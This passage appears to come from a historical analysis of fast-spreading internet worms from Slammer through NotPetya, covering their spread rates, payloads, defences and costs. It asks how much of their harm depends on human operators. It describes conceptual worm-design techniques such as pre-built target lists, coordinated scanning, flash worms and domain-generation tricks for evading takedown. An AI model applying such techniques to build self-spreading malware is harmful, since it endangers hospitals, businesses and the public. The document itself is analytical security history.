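The doubling time also implies a scan rate. Dividing 0.69 by 8.5 gives a b of 0.082 per second, and the formula for b then gives an r of about 4,700 probes per second, close to the measured average of 4,000. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) also reports an average of 4,700 packets per second from 46 infected machines at a laboratory and a university, although those sites probably had better connections than most.

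Slammer's reported doubling time of 8.5 seconds is probably too long. Moore and colleagues also estimated the infection rate, b, directly, at seven new infections per minute from each infected machine. At that rate, the doubling time, ln 2/b, is 5.9 seconds. The 8.5 seconds is close to 1/b, the time in which the number of infected machines grows by a factor of about 2.7. Their doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red has the same problem, since it equals 1/b for a b of 1.6 per hour. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, which shares several authors with the Slammer analysis, calls 8.5 seconds a "time constant", the usual term for 1/b.

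With the shorter doubling time, Slammer would have reached half of 75,000 machines in 96 seconds, and each machine would have needed to send about 6,700 probes per second, well above the measured 4,000. However, 75,000 was a minimum, and CAIDA later gave a range of 75,000 to 100,000. At the top of that range, the implied rate is 5,000, which is fairly close to the measured rate given the uncertainty in b.

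With either doubling time, the equation predicts that Slammer would infect 90% of vulnerable machines in under three minutes. The researchers could establish only that it did so within ten, partly because their monitors could not show exactly when each machine was infected. The worm also slowed down. If 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 probes per second, the total would have been 300 million per second, but the measured total peaked at about 55 million, or roughly 730 per machine, just under three minutes into the outbreak.

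Slammer slowed because its copies filled the network links they needed to spread. Once one copy had filled an organisation's connection to the Internet, a second infected machine behind the same connection added almost no scanning traffic. Some networks also failed or shut down. The growth equation treats r as a constant, but for Slammer r fell as I rose. *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* adds this bandwidth limit to the equation and reproduces Slammer's total scan rate. Congestion delayed the worm by only minutes, because even at the reduced rate an average address received a probe every 78 seconds.

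Slammer's author also made mistakes in generating random numbers, so each copy could reach only some of the possible addresses, however long it ran. But a copy's starting value depended on how long its machine had been switched on, so different copies covered different sets of addresses, and together they covered the whole Internet. Using the same starting value in every copy had crippled the first version of Code Red.

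Nobody has identified Slammer's author. *Slammer Worm Dissection* describes the worm's programming as decent but unremarkable, and much of the code came from a published demonstration of the flaw it exploited.

### The disruption from Slammer

Slammer disabled data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and it interfered with elections. Most of the harm came from machines inside the affected organisations, where one or two infected servers could fill the link to the outside and cut off every other computer. The flood of packets to constantly changing addresses also used up the memory or processing power of network equipment, and several switches in Berkeley's computer science department crashed.

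Within an hour, many sites had started to block the worm's packets. This was unusually easy because the packets were simple to recognise and few legitimate programs used the same channel across the Internet. Blocking relieved the congestion but came too late to prevent many infections.

Most operators could disconnect an infected machine, install the patch and switch it back on with little or no lasting damage. The worm's author had chosen not to make it more destructive. Nicholas Weaver, one of the analysts, told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the disks of infected machines.

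### Witty, a fast worm that destroyed data

Fourteen months later, somebody released the Witty worm, which did destroy data. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) reports that it began to spread on the evening of 19 March 2004 through a flaw in firewall and intrusion-detection products from Internet Security Systems. *CAIDA Researchers Track the Wicked Witty Worm* (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2004) quotes Shannon calling it the first widespread Internet worm with a destructive payload.

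Witty sent 20,000 packets to random addresses, then overwrote a random section of the machine's disk, and repeated the cycle. Over time the damage made the machine unusable. Shannon and Moore explain that the worm also varied the size of its packets, which made them harder to filter.

A payload that destroys its host also destroys a source of new copies, so the speed of the damage matters. Only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable to Witty, or one address in 358,000. An infected machine therefore had to send an average of about 18 batches of packets for each new infection, even at the start of the outbreak. If the worm had wiped the whole disk after one batch, most copies would have destroyed their hosts before infecting another machine, and the outbreak would have died out.

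However, connection speeds varied so much that the average is misleading. According to measurements in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, more than 60% of infected machines sent only 11 to 60 packets per second, which is typical of home broadband. These machines would have needed 5 to 30 minutes to send a single batch. The fastest machines sent thousands of packets per second and probably did most of the spreading. Witty took only half an hour longer than Slammer to reach its vulnerable population, so many of the slower machines would have completed just a few batches by then. The number of infected machines then fell quickly, which CAIDA attributes to the payload, filtering and patching.

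Moore and colleagues warned in 2003 that using less common software no longer gave people much protection from worms that guess addresses, because a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour. The Witty worm later spread through a population of only 12,000.

### Forecasts of faster worms

Weaver had predicted such speeds before Slammer. Soon after Code Red, Science News reported his argument that a better-designed worm could infect every vulnerable machine in the world in about 15 minutes. He called such a worm a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about 15 minutes of fame.

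Staniford and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that a worm spends most of its time getting started. At an initial growth rate b of 1.8 per hour, Code Red would need about five hours to get from one machine to 10,000, and only two more to reach half of its eventual 359,000. A worm's author could skip most of those five hours by collecting a list of likely targets beforehand.

They also proposed a way for copies to avoid scanning the same addresses. All copies would go through the same shuffled list of every Internet address, each starting at a different place. When a copy reached a machine that already had the worm, it would jump to a new random place in the list, since another copy must already have been working on the addresses that followed. If it reached several infected machines in a row without finding a new one to infect, it would stop. In their simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines,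 a worm with both improvements infected almost all of them in roughly 15 minutes. Most copies had stopped scanning by the end, although none had any information about the outbreak as a whole. The copies appear to coordinate because the worm's author planned the search in advance, but each copy only follows a local rule.

Slammer used neither technique but still spread faster than the 15-minute forecast, because it scanned as fast as its connection allowed. Staniford and colleagues had also pointed out that a worm could do this.

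In 2002 Staniford and colleagues described a "flash worm", which would carry a nearly complete list of vulnerable machines and so would hardly have to search. They thought it could infect most of its targets in under 30 seconds. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, they wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time. They simulated a worm that started on one very well-connected machine, which sent copies to 9,260 others, each with a list of 107 more to infect. It reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. The worm spread in only two steps, so packets crossing the Internet took up much of that time.

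A flash worm would depend heavily on the accuracy of its list. If one address in ten were not vulnerable, the paper's formula implies that the simulated design would miss about 19% of the listed machines, including the 10% it could never infect. A worm in which each copy infects only two others would need many more steps and would miss about 85%, because one bad address near the start cuts off every machine that would have been infected through it. No flash worm had appeared by 2004, and none has become publicly known since.

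The 2002 paper also forecast a slow worm that sends no probes. It would wait for people to visit an infected website or swap files with an infected machine, and spread through that ordinary traffic. Staniford and colleagues argued that such a worm could take control of ten million machines through a file-sharing network. This forecast is hard to check, because a worm that spread this way successfully might go unnoticed.

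### How fast a defence would have to react

If worms could spread faster than system administrators could respond, the defence would have to be automatic. In the quarantine study, Moore and colleagues used simulations to work out how quickly it would have to act. They compared two methods: blocking all traffic from machines known to be infected, and blocking any packet containing the worm's code.

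Blocking infected machines individually could contain a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes per second from each infected one, only if the defence reacted within 20 minutes. That is 1/b for such a worm, the average time an infected machine takes to infect another at the start of the outbreak. If the defence cuts off each machine sooner, each infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. For Slammer, 1/b was about 8.5 seconds.

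Blocking by content allowed defenders up to two hours to respond, because once they can recognise the code, they can stop every copy at once. But for a simulated worm sending 1,000 probes per second, the limit fell to two minutes. Its b was about five per minute, lower than the estimate of seven for Slammer, so defenders would have had less than two minutes to detect Slammer, work out how to recognise it and distribute the filter everywhere.

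These figures apply only if every network takes part. In a more realistic simulation, filters at the edge of 75% of customer networks still let a worm like Code Red infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected Internet providers kept infections below 5%. But against a worm that sent 100 probes per second, even the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. The worm spread through the roughly 1% of routes between vulnerable machines that they could not filter.

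### The worst-case worm

In "A Worst-Case Worm" (2004), Weaver and Vern Paxson tried to estimate how much damage a worm could do if its author set out to cause as much as possible. They imagined an attacker with the resources of a state, who targets services that run on most Windows computers and adds a highly destructive payload. Their crude calculation put the damage to the United States at $50 billion, about 19 times the usual figure for Code Red (Bekker, 2004, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*). They wanted to give society some idea of how much to spend on defences.

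Any such figure depends on guesses about how many machines the worm would reach and how much data their owners would permanently lose. No worm since then, including those of 2017, is thought to have cost as much. But Slammer and Witty had shown that the main ingredients of such a worm were feasible, since Slammer spread too fast for anyone to stop and Witty destroyed data as it spread.

### Why fast worms became rarer

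Moore and colleagues expected fast worms to become a standard tool for attackers. Worms that scan for victims persisted, but outbreaks like Slammer became uncommon after 2004.

One reason for the decline is that fewer vulnerable machines were directly reachable. In August 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that switched on its firewall by default, and more homes connected through routers that blocked unsolicited traffic. Both changes reduce N, which limits how many machines a worm can infect and how fast it spreads. IPv6, the newer Internet address system, was too little used in the 2000s to explain the decline then, but it makes guessing addresses almost hopeless. A standard local network alone has 2^64 addresses, and a machine sending 4,000 probes per second would need about 146 million years to try them all.

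Attackers also had less to gain from speed. Dark Reading's *Post-Warhol Worms* (2007) lists speed of spread, length of survival and amount of damage as the main considerations in designing a large worm. Slammer spread very fast but was so conspicuous that administrators began blocking it within the hour. Criminals who wanted to send spam or steal passwords needed machines that stayed infected for months without their owners noticing. *Characterising heterogeneity in vulnerable hosts on worm propagation* describes worms as having become a main tool for recruiting machines into botnets, sets of infected machines that an operator commands remotely. Slammer would have been a poor tool for this because it gave its author no way to send commands to infected machines. There is little direct evidence of what worm authors wanted, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to this change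 and how much to firewalls.

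## Conficker, Stuxnet, Mirai and the question of who is in control, 2008 to 2016

Slammer's author could not reach the worm after releasing it. Conficker, which began to spread among Windows computers in November 2008, checked for new instructions every few hours. Like Slammer, it could not change its own rules, but for five months somebody kept replacing them in response to what defenders did. The developers of Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010, built almost all of their planning into the program before releasing it. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, was a simple program whose operators picked its victims day by day.

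### Conficker and the people who fought it

Four weeks before Conficker appeared, Microsoft patched the flaw that the worm used, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, reports that the research institute SRI detected about 3,000 infected computers an hour for most of 20 November 2008. This was little more than the usual activity from older worms. The rate began to rise at 6 p.m. and reached 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning. That is about five doublings in 15 hours, while Slammer doubled five times in under a minute. Conficker limited its use of bandwidth and processing power, so owners had less reason to notice it. By the end of December, SRI had counted more than 1.5 million infected addresses in 206 countries.

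A second version, released on 29 December, also spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. People who saved their files to a stick before cleaning a computer could reinstall the worm when they plugged the stick back in. This version disabled popular antivirus programs. A later one blocked security companies' websites and deleted the restore points that let an owner return Windows to an earlier state. It also checked once a second for running programs with the names of known security tools and shut them down. These rules complicate Carlsmith's claim that systems that do not plan do not resist being stopped, though each rule covered only what the worm's author had already thought of.

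Every copy of Conficker generated the same list of 250 website names each day and tried to connect to them for instructions. The operators could reach the infected machines by registering any one of those names, so anyone trying to cut them off had to block all 250 every day. Conficker also used encryption to stop anyone else who registered a name from taking over the machines.

Researchers soon worked out the formula behind the lists and could compute future ones. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage Internet names formed the Conficker Working Group. The group registered the names first and pointed them at its own servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded each infected machine that made contact. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it held every name on the lists for the next ten days.

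Four days later a new version appeared that could receive updates without using the names. By early March another version, usually called Conficker C, was generating 50,000 names a day under the national endings of more than 100 countries. It also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. Each copy tried only 500 of the names a day, so if it chose them at random, registering one name would reach only about 1% of the copies that day. Some members of the group suspected that the long list was a decoy, meant to exhaust them while updates travelled between machines.

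The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national registries to cooperate, and most did. But members missed one name on 10 March and another on 17 March, and nearly a million machines in all upgraded to Conficker C. Newspapers expected a catastrophe on 1 April, when the long lists came into use, but nothing happened. About a week later the operators used the machine-to-machine channel to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. The program that delivered them removed itself on 3 May, leaving Conficker C in place. The Rendon Group found no later attempt by the operators to update any version.

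Between February and April, the operators and their machines together behaved much like a planner. When the working group blocked the domain names, the operators released a new version that got around the block. The copies of the Morris worm could not adapt in this way when they met an unexpected directory. The operators did all the planning, and the Conficker copies only installed the result. When the working group cut the connection between them, the botnet therefore lost most of its ability to adapt, but the copies kept spreading.

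### Conficker without its operators

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured Conficker infections using sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted the addresses that made contact in each hour, because German Internet providers, for example, typically gave each customer a new address every day, so one infected computer could appear as seven in a week. Hourly counts miss many infected machines but allow fairer comparisons between countries and over time.

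For each of 62 countries, they fitted the same S-shaped growth curve that researchers had used for Code Red, followed by a steady percentage decline. If H is the number of infections at the peak, the number t weeks later is:

H × e^(−γt)

The median rate of decline, γ, was 0.009 per week. At that rate, infections fell by 37% a year and took about 77 weeks to halve.

The peaks clustered around the last weeks of 2010, some 20 months after the operators' last known update. By then the patch had been available for two years, and the operators had long been unable to reach most copies. The Rendon Group thought that the number of infections had levelled off at about six million addresses by the end of 2009, so later growth may have been modest. But nobody had to guide the worm for it to sustain a population of that size or to grow further. Asghari and colleagues think the population stopped growing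 mainly because the worm ran out of vulnerable machines.

Countries with national programmes to help people remove infections from their computers did no better against Conficker than comparable countries without such programmes. Two North American Internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so people with infected computers were apparently less likely than average to replace them. Nearly a million machines still had the worm at the end of the study.

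More recent figures are hard to reconcile with that decline. At 37% a year, a million machines in 2014 would have shrunk to about 100,000 by 2019, but *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) gives an estimate of up to 500,000. Either the decline slowed or the estimates count different things. Smarter MSP, a trade blog, cites an estimate of 150,000 detections a month in September 2020, although one machine can produce many detections.

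Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus software, at $50 to $100 each, so the campaign may not have been as low-yield as Bekker describes. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme. Most of the damage that Conficker did without its operators came from leaving machines open to other malware. In late 2014, about 15% of the IP addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, also had Conficker. Some of these matches are false because IP addresses are reassigned, but comparing the two lists day by day still gave an overlap of 6%.

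Nobody could easily shut down the remaining copies. The working group held the domain names, but it could not issue commands because of the worm's encryption. The operators could issue commands, but to remove the older versions they would have needed domain names that the working group had taken. Several people told the Rendon Group that a government or a skilled criminal group might still be able to hijack the infected machines with considerable effort.

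### Stuxnet, a plan written in advance

Stuxnet's developers could not rely on sending it instructions, because the machines they most wanted to reach, at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, were not connected to the Internet. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm. Neither government has officially acknowledged doing so.

According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), Stuxnet's final purpose was to reprogram the small industrial computers that run machinery and to hide the changes from the people operating it. The payload acted only if it found a particular arrangement of controllers and motor drives that matched the centrifuges at Natanz. Elsewhere, the worm could spread but left the machinery alone.

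Stuxnet's developers made it hide its changes to counter the plant's operators before they noticed anything wrong, much as the intruders in Ukraine did by sabotaging relay devices. Those intruders could watch the operators and adapt, whereas Stuxnet's developers had to work out beforehand what the plant contained and how its staff would react. They needed detailed models of the world to do this, but the worm itself contained only the resulting instructions.

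Stuxnet's developers revised their plan between versions. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes a version that was in circulation by November 2007. It tried to damage the centrifuges by closing valves, and it spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. Later versions spread much more aggressively, which gave the worm more chances to enter an isolated plant on a laptop or USB stick but also put more copies in places its developers had no interest in.

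Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* explains that Stuxnet recorded the time and some details of the machine at every new infection, so researchers could trace its spread unusually well. McCaney (2011), in *Symantec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilities*, reports that Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, which the attackers targeted between June 2009 and May 2010. By the end of September 2010 the worm had reached about 100,000 machines, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

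Stuxnet's developers had tried to limit its spread. An infected USB stick could pass the worm to only three computers, and all copies were set to stop spreading in June 2012. But the three-computer limit does not prevent exponential growth, because each of those computers can infect more sticks.

In June 2010 a small Belarusian security company found Stuxnet on a customer's computer in Iran, and within months researchers around the world had analyzed it in detail. An exposed human spy would have stopped or changed methods, but the copies of Stuxnet kept spreading by the same rules. By the time it was exposed, the worm had probably done much of what its creators wanted, since Iran had taken about 1,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009, but they had planned its spread far less successfully than the sabotage.

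### Mirai and its operators

Mirai infected home routers, security cameras and video recorders, many of which still had their factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes how it spread. An infected device probed random Internet addresses and, when another device answered, tried ten logins chosen at random from a list of 62. If one worked, the infected device sent the address and login to a server belonging to the operators. A separate program, the loader, then logged in and installed Mirai.

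The infected devices found new victims but did not copy the program themselves, so Mirai barely counts as a worm. Nobody had to approve each infection, but the operators could have stopped their botnet's growth by switching off the loader.

Mirai first appeared on 1 August 2016, after a single machine had scanned the Internet for about two hours. It infected 834 devices in the first minute, 11,000 in the first ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues give an early doubling time of 75 minutes, but no single rate fits these numbers. At that rate, Mirai would have grown from 11,000 devices to 64,500 in just over three hours. The initial burst probably came from the loader infecting a list of devices that the first scan had found. Staniford and colleagues had described this way of giving a worm a head start in theory in 2002.

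After that, Mirai spread fairly slowly, perhaps because guessing passwords often failed or because the loader could not keep up. The devices were also weak, and most sent less than 250 bytes of probes per second, about one six-thousandth of Slammer's rate. Even so, 200,000 to 300,000 devices were infected for much of September, and the number peaked at 600,000 in late November before falling to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

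Conficker had infected several times as many machines as Mirai, but *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) judges Mirai far more disruptive. The main reason is that Mirai's operators used their machines, sending them commands to flood particular websites or networks with traffic. Antonakakis and colleagues identified more than 15,000 such attacks in five months. An infected camera held no information about why the operators had chosen a target.

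The operators chose victims according to their grudges and business interests. Bursztein writes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that an attack in September 2016 overwhelmed the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who exposes cybercriminals. The attack was so large that the company protecting his site withdrew its help. Many of the other targets were servers for the video game Minecraft. Lonestar Cell, a telephone company in Liberia, suffered 616 attacks. Daniel Kaye, the operator responsible, later admitted that a competitor had paid him $10,000 to disrupt Lonestar.

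On 30 September the author published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum. Other people quickly set up botnets with it, and researchers found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. Bursztein thinks there were fewer than 33 operators, because several groups attacked the same targets. Mirai also shut down rival infections, including other versions of itself, so the botnets competed for devices.

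One of the new botnets attacked Dyn on 21 October. Dyn translated website names into Internet addresses for many large companies, and the attack left people unable to reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Bursztein argues that the attack was part of a feud between gamers, because the botnet's other targets were all related to gaming. Newspapers described it as an attempt to take down the Internet.

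In November a version written by Kaye knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline. He had added a new way of breaking into routers, but his code was faulty and disabled them. At his trial in Germany he said he had only wanted to control them quietly. This is plausible, because an offline router is no use in a botnet, though a defendant has an obvious reason to say it.

### The objection that a worm is only its author's tool

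One could argue from these cases that worms are dangerous only because people are. Somebody decides what a worm is for, writes its rules and often steers it after release. On this view, Conficker is like a letter bomb, which does not plan but carries out a person's plan. Worms would therefore be no evidence about what a replicator could do without a planner behind it.

The objection is right about the most precise harms. No fixed rule for spreading would have led Stuxnet to sabotage centrifuges, or Mirai to attack a telephone company in Liberia 616 times. Governments have also made worms for their own purposes, as Russian military intelligence did with NotPetya in 2017. The objection also holds after Mirai's code was published. Its author lost control of what happened next, but other people took over the planning.

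But an author who plans what a worm is for does not necessarily control what it does. Kaye wanted working routers but disabled 900,000 of them. Stuxnet's authors wanted to reach one plant, but the worm infected tens of thousands of machines in other countries. Conficker nearly caused a similar accident because the formula it used to generate domain names did not check who owned them. One of its names for 13 March 2009 already belonged to Southwest Airlines. Millions of infected machines were due to contact the site that day, which could have slowed it or shut it down, but the airline redirected the address in time. There is no sign that Conficker's author meant to harm the airline.

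A defender of the objection can reply that all tools cause accidents, and that a driver who hits another car by accident was still driving. Accidents like Kaye's show that the authors planned badly, but they may still have done all the planning.

The years after April 2009 are harder to explain this way. Conficker's operators had lost most of their machines and apparently given up on the rest, yet infections in many countries kept rising until late 2010. A landmine can also kill someone decades after the army that laid it has gone home, but a minefield does not grow. The worm's author is still to blame for those infections, but blame does not require control, and by then nobody could stop the worm by arresting or persuading its author.

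Mozi, a botnet of routers and cameras that appeared in 2019, has also kept spreading without an operator. Every infected device stores the program and passes it to new victims, so there is no central loader to switch off. In 2023 either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update designed to shut it down. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of about 12,500 infected hosts a day in 2025 (*MoZombie*, 2026), close to the numbers earlier researchers reported when the botnet had operators. They saw no new versions of the program or new instructions.

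The median identifier in their data lasted only about ten hours. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) explains that Mozi survives a restart and then takes a new identifier, so many of the short lifetimes may be restarts. They don't necessarily mean that owners clean their devices quickly and Mozi constantly reinfects them. Mozi does still reach new devices. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani Internet provider rose from 4 to more than 1,000. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that somebody had connected a batch of old, vulnerable equipment.

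These abandoned populations have so far done much less harm than botnets with active operators. Conficker infected millions of machines for years without doing anything as disruptive as the attack on Dyn. The objection holds to that extent, since most of the malicious intent has come from people, who have also chosen nearly all of the targets, but the worms have been able to persist without them. Mozi's most common instructions still direct infected devices to report to a server that appears to be offline, and Mohammed and colleagues warn that its operators could revive the botnet if they returned.

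## WannaCry, NotPetya and the package worms, 2017 to 2026

WannaCry and NotPetya appeared within seven weeks of each other in 2017 and cost companies and hospitals billions of dollars. Both worms made the data on infected machines unreadable by following rules that people had written before release. Unlike Conficker and Mozi, they needed no instructions from an operator to do serious harm.

### WannaCry

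WannaCry began to spread on the morning of Friday 12 May 2017. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the *Investigation* (2017) by Britain's National Audit Office.

WannaCry got in through a flaw in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency had written a tool called EternalBlue to exploit this flaw, and a hacking group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. The people who wrote WannaCry therefore did not have to find their own way into Windows, much as Slammer's author had relied on a published demonstration. Each copy of the worm contacted random Internet addresses to look for more machines with the flaw. It could also spread between computers inside an organisation without anyone opening an e-mail.

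Microsoft had released a patch in March, two months before the attack. NHS Digital, the technology agency of England's National Health Service (NHS), sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking the trusts that run hospitals and other health services to install it. The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they did. NHS Digital had inspected computer security at 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched, but most of the infected machines ran Windows 7 and could have had the patch. Properly managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched machines.

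WannaCry locked staff out of computers at 34 NHS trusts and 595 general practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. Because they had received no advice, some of these shut down their e-mail and other systems as a precaution, as many sites did during the Morris worm. Others relied on records or test results from an infected trust. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

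NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, excluding follow-up visits, and used the normal ratio of follow-ups to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) used hospital records to compare infected trusts with all the others. They attributed about 13,500 cancelled outpatient appointments to the attack, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9,500 to 17,600. Their comparison treats the 46 trusts that were disrupted but not infected as unaffected, which may explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

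Estimates of the cost differ much more. Admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6% during the week, and Ghafur and colleagues valued all the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million. The UK government, in *Securing cyber resilience in health and care*, estimated £92 million. Of this, £72 million was for restoring computer systems, which Ghafur and colleagues did not try to measure. The government had only a few anecdotal reports of such costs, so it estimated them from the size of each organisation and the severity of the disruption. It based another £19 million on the assumption that the attack disrupted 1% of all care for a week. The total may well be the right order of magnitude, but it is not precise.

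NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, though they call this a crude measure. For example, the NHS cancelled urgent appointments for suspected cancer for at least 139 patients, and this measure would not capture any effect of those delays.

The usual estimate of WannaCry's worldwide cost is $4 billion, which The Loop, a political science blog, attributes to the risk-modelling firm Cyence. If the worm infected 200,000 computers, that averages $20,000 each. Either the estimate is too high, the worm infected many more machines, or a typical infection stopped a great deal of business.

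### The web address that stopped it

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped WannaCry by accident on its first day. He explains how in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a post on his website. When he ran a captured copy on a test machine that afternoon, it tried to reach an unregistered web address, so he registered it. He had registered several thousand other addresses over the previous year to track infected machines, as the Conficker Working Group had done.

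For several hours Hutchins did not know what the address was for. One of his employees told him that registering it had set off the encryption everywhere, while another researcher announced that doing so had stopped the worm. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. When he blocked the address on his test machine and ran the worm again, it encrypted his files.

Each copy of WannaCry tried to connect to this address before it encrypted anything, and exited if the connection succeeded. Once Hutchins owned the address, copies all over the world received a reply and exited. Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy defence against researchers, who often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system. Some sandboxes answer requests for any web address, so a reply from an unregistered address would suggest a sandbox. Some people took the check for a deliberate emergency stop, like the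 one in the Xerox worms.

This test worked only as long as nobody registered the address, and the copies could not detect that somebody had. A human intruder whose tools stopped working in every country at once would suspect something other than a sandbox. He could look up the address, see that someone had registered it that afternoon, and carry on without the test. WannaCry contained the test but no representation of its purpose, so a reply stopped it on a hospital computer just as it did on a researcher's. The large number of copies did not help, because they all had the same rule and failed at the same step.

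A better rule would have prevented anyone from switching off WannaCry by registering one domain name. Hutchins points out that Necurs, an older piece of malware, looks up five random addresses and exits only if all five give the same answer. WannaCry's developers had not thought of this check, and it could not be added to copies already released.

People could still change the program, and by 15 May a version with a different address was circulating. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered that address too, and that about one machine a second then contacted it. The off switch also worked only for copies that could reach the Internet, so a hospital that disconnected as a precaution would have lost this protection.

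Requests for the first address began at about 9 a.m. British time, and Hutchins registered it between 2:30 and 6:23 p.m., so the worm ran freely for five and a half to nine and a half hours. Of the 34 locked-out trusts, 29 were in two NHS regions. NHS England thinks this is because the worm reached those regions early in the day, which suggests that the off switch protected many trusts elsewhere. Ghafur and colleagues calculate that if the worm had affected every trust as badly as the infected ones, the lost hospital activity would have come to £35 million instead of £5.9 million.

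### NotPetya

NotPetya could spread even to computers that had Microsoft's patch. Its creators released it on 27 June 2017 through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms widely used to report taxes. They had planted a back door in the program, so the worm arrived as part of an update from a supplier its victims trusted. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that the worm reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

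Inside a company's network, the worm used EternalBlue against machines without the patch. It also used Mimikatz, a tool that finds administrators' passwords in a computer's memory, and logged in to other machines with the passwords it found. A company that had patched nearly all of its computers could therefore still lose them if the worm landed on one that held an administrator's password.

NotPetya displayed a demand for $300 and resembled Petya, a ransomware program from 2016. But it did not keep track of the decryption keys, so its creators could not have restored the files of anyone who paid. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers over ten days, while dockside staff in New York and New Jersey worked on paper. The drug maker Merck stopped production and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, had to borrow vaccines from the US government's emergency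 stockpile. Two hospitals in Pennsylvania lost their systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week.

The British and American governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. Russia denied it and, as Fortune (2018) reported, pointed out that the worm had infected Russian computers too. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced the indictment of six members of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. No court has tested these accusations.

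The same indictment covers the attack on Ukraine's power companies in December 2015. If the charges are right, a single military unit carried out both operations. The intruders caused the blackout by hand, and it stayed within the region they had chosen. Eighteen months later the unit released a worm that ran by fixed rules and reached more than 60 countries, including Russia.

### Where the figure of $10 billion comes from

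Almost every account of NotPetya puts its cost at $10 billion. When the White House blamed Russia for the attack, its statement referred only to "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018). Andy Greenberg made the $10 billion figure widely known in a *Wired* article later in 2018, and later papers cite him for it, including *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). He attributed it to a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, formerly the president's homeland security adviser, had confirmed. The government does not appear to have published the calculation, so outsiders cannot check what it includes.

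The losses companies disclosed add up to much less. Crosignani and colleagues found eight listed companies that the worm hit directly, with total costs of $1.8 billion. Merck reported $670 million, FedEx $400 million, Maersk $300 million and the food company Mondelez $180 million. Some of these figures kept growing. FedEx, for example, first disclosed $300 million, and the insurance data company Verisk later put FedEx's loss at about $1 billion.

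Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher, tried to account for the full $10 billion in a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, but could trace only $4.9 billion. That total includes $1.7 billion for Merck, based on insurance data; using the company's own figure instead would lower the total to about $3.9 billion. It also includes up to $560 million for Ukraine, which has a weaker basis. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traces that figure to Ukraine's finance minister, who had offered 0.5% of GDP as his "boldest assumption". The news article that first reported the remark no longer seems to be available.

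Crosignani and colleagues also looked for losses further down the supply chain by comparing the profits of 233 customers of the eight companies with those of similar firms that had other suppliers. The customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison group. From this they calculate that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies the worm hit directly. Customers with at least five suppliers in the same industry showed no loss, which supports the idea that the disruption caused the drop. The standard error of the estimate is 0.6 percentage points, so the true drop could plausibly be between about 0.1% and 2.5% of assets. Some of the missing profit presumably went to competitors, in which case the loss to the world as a whole was smaller.

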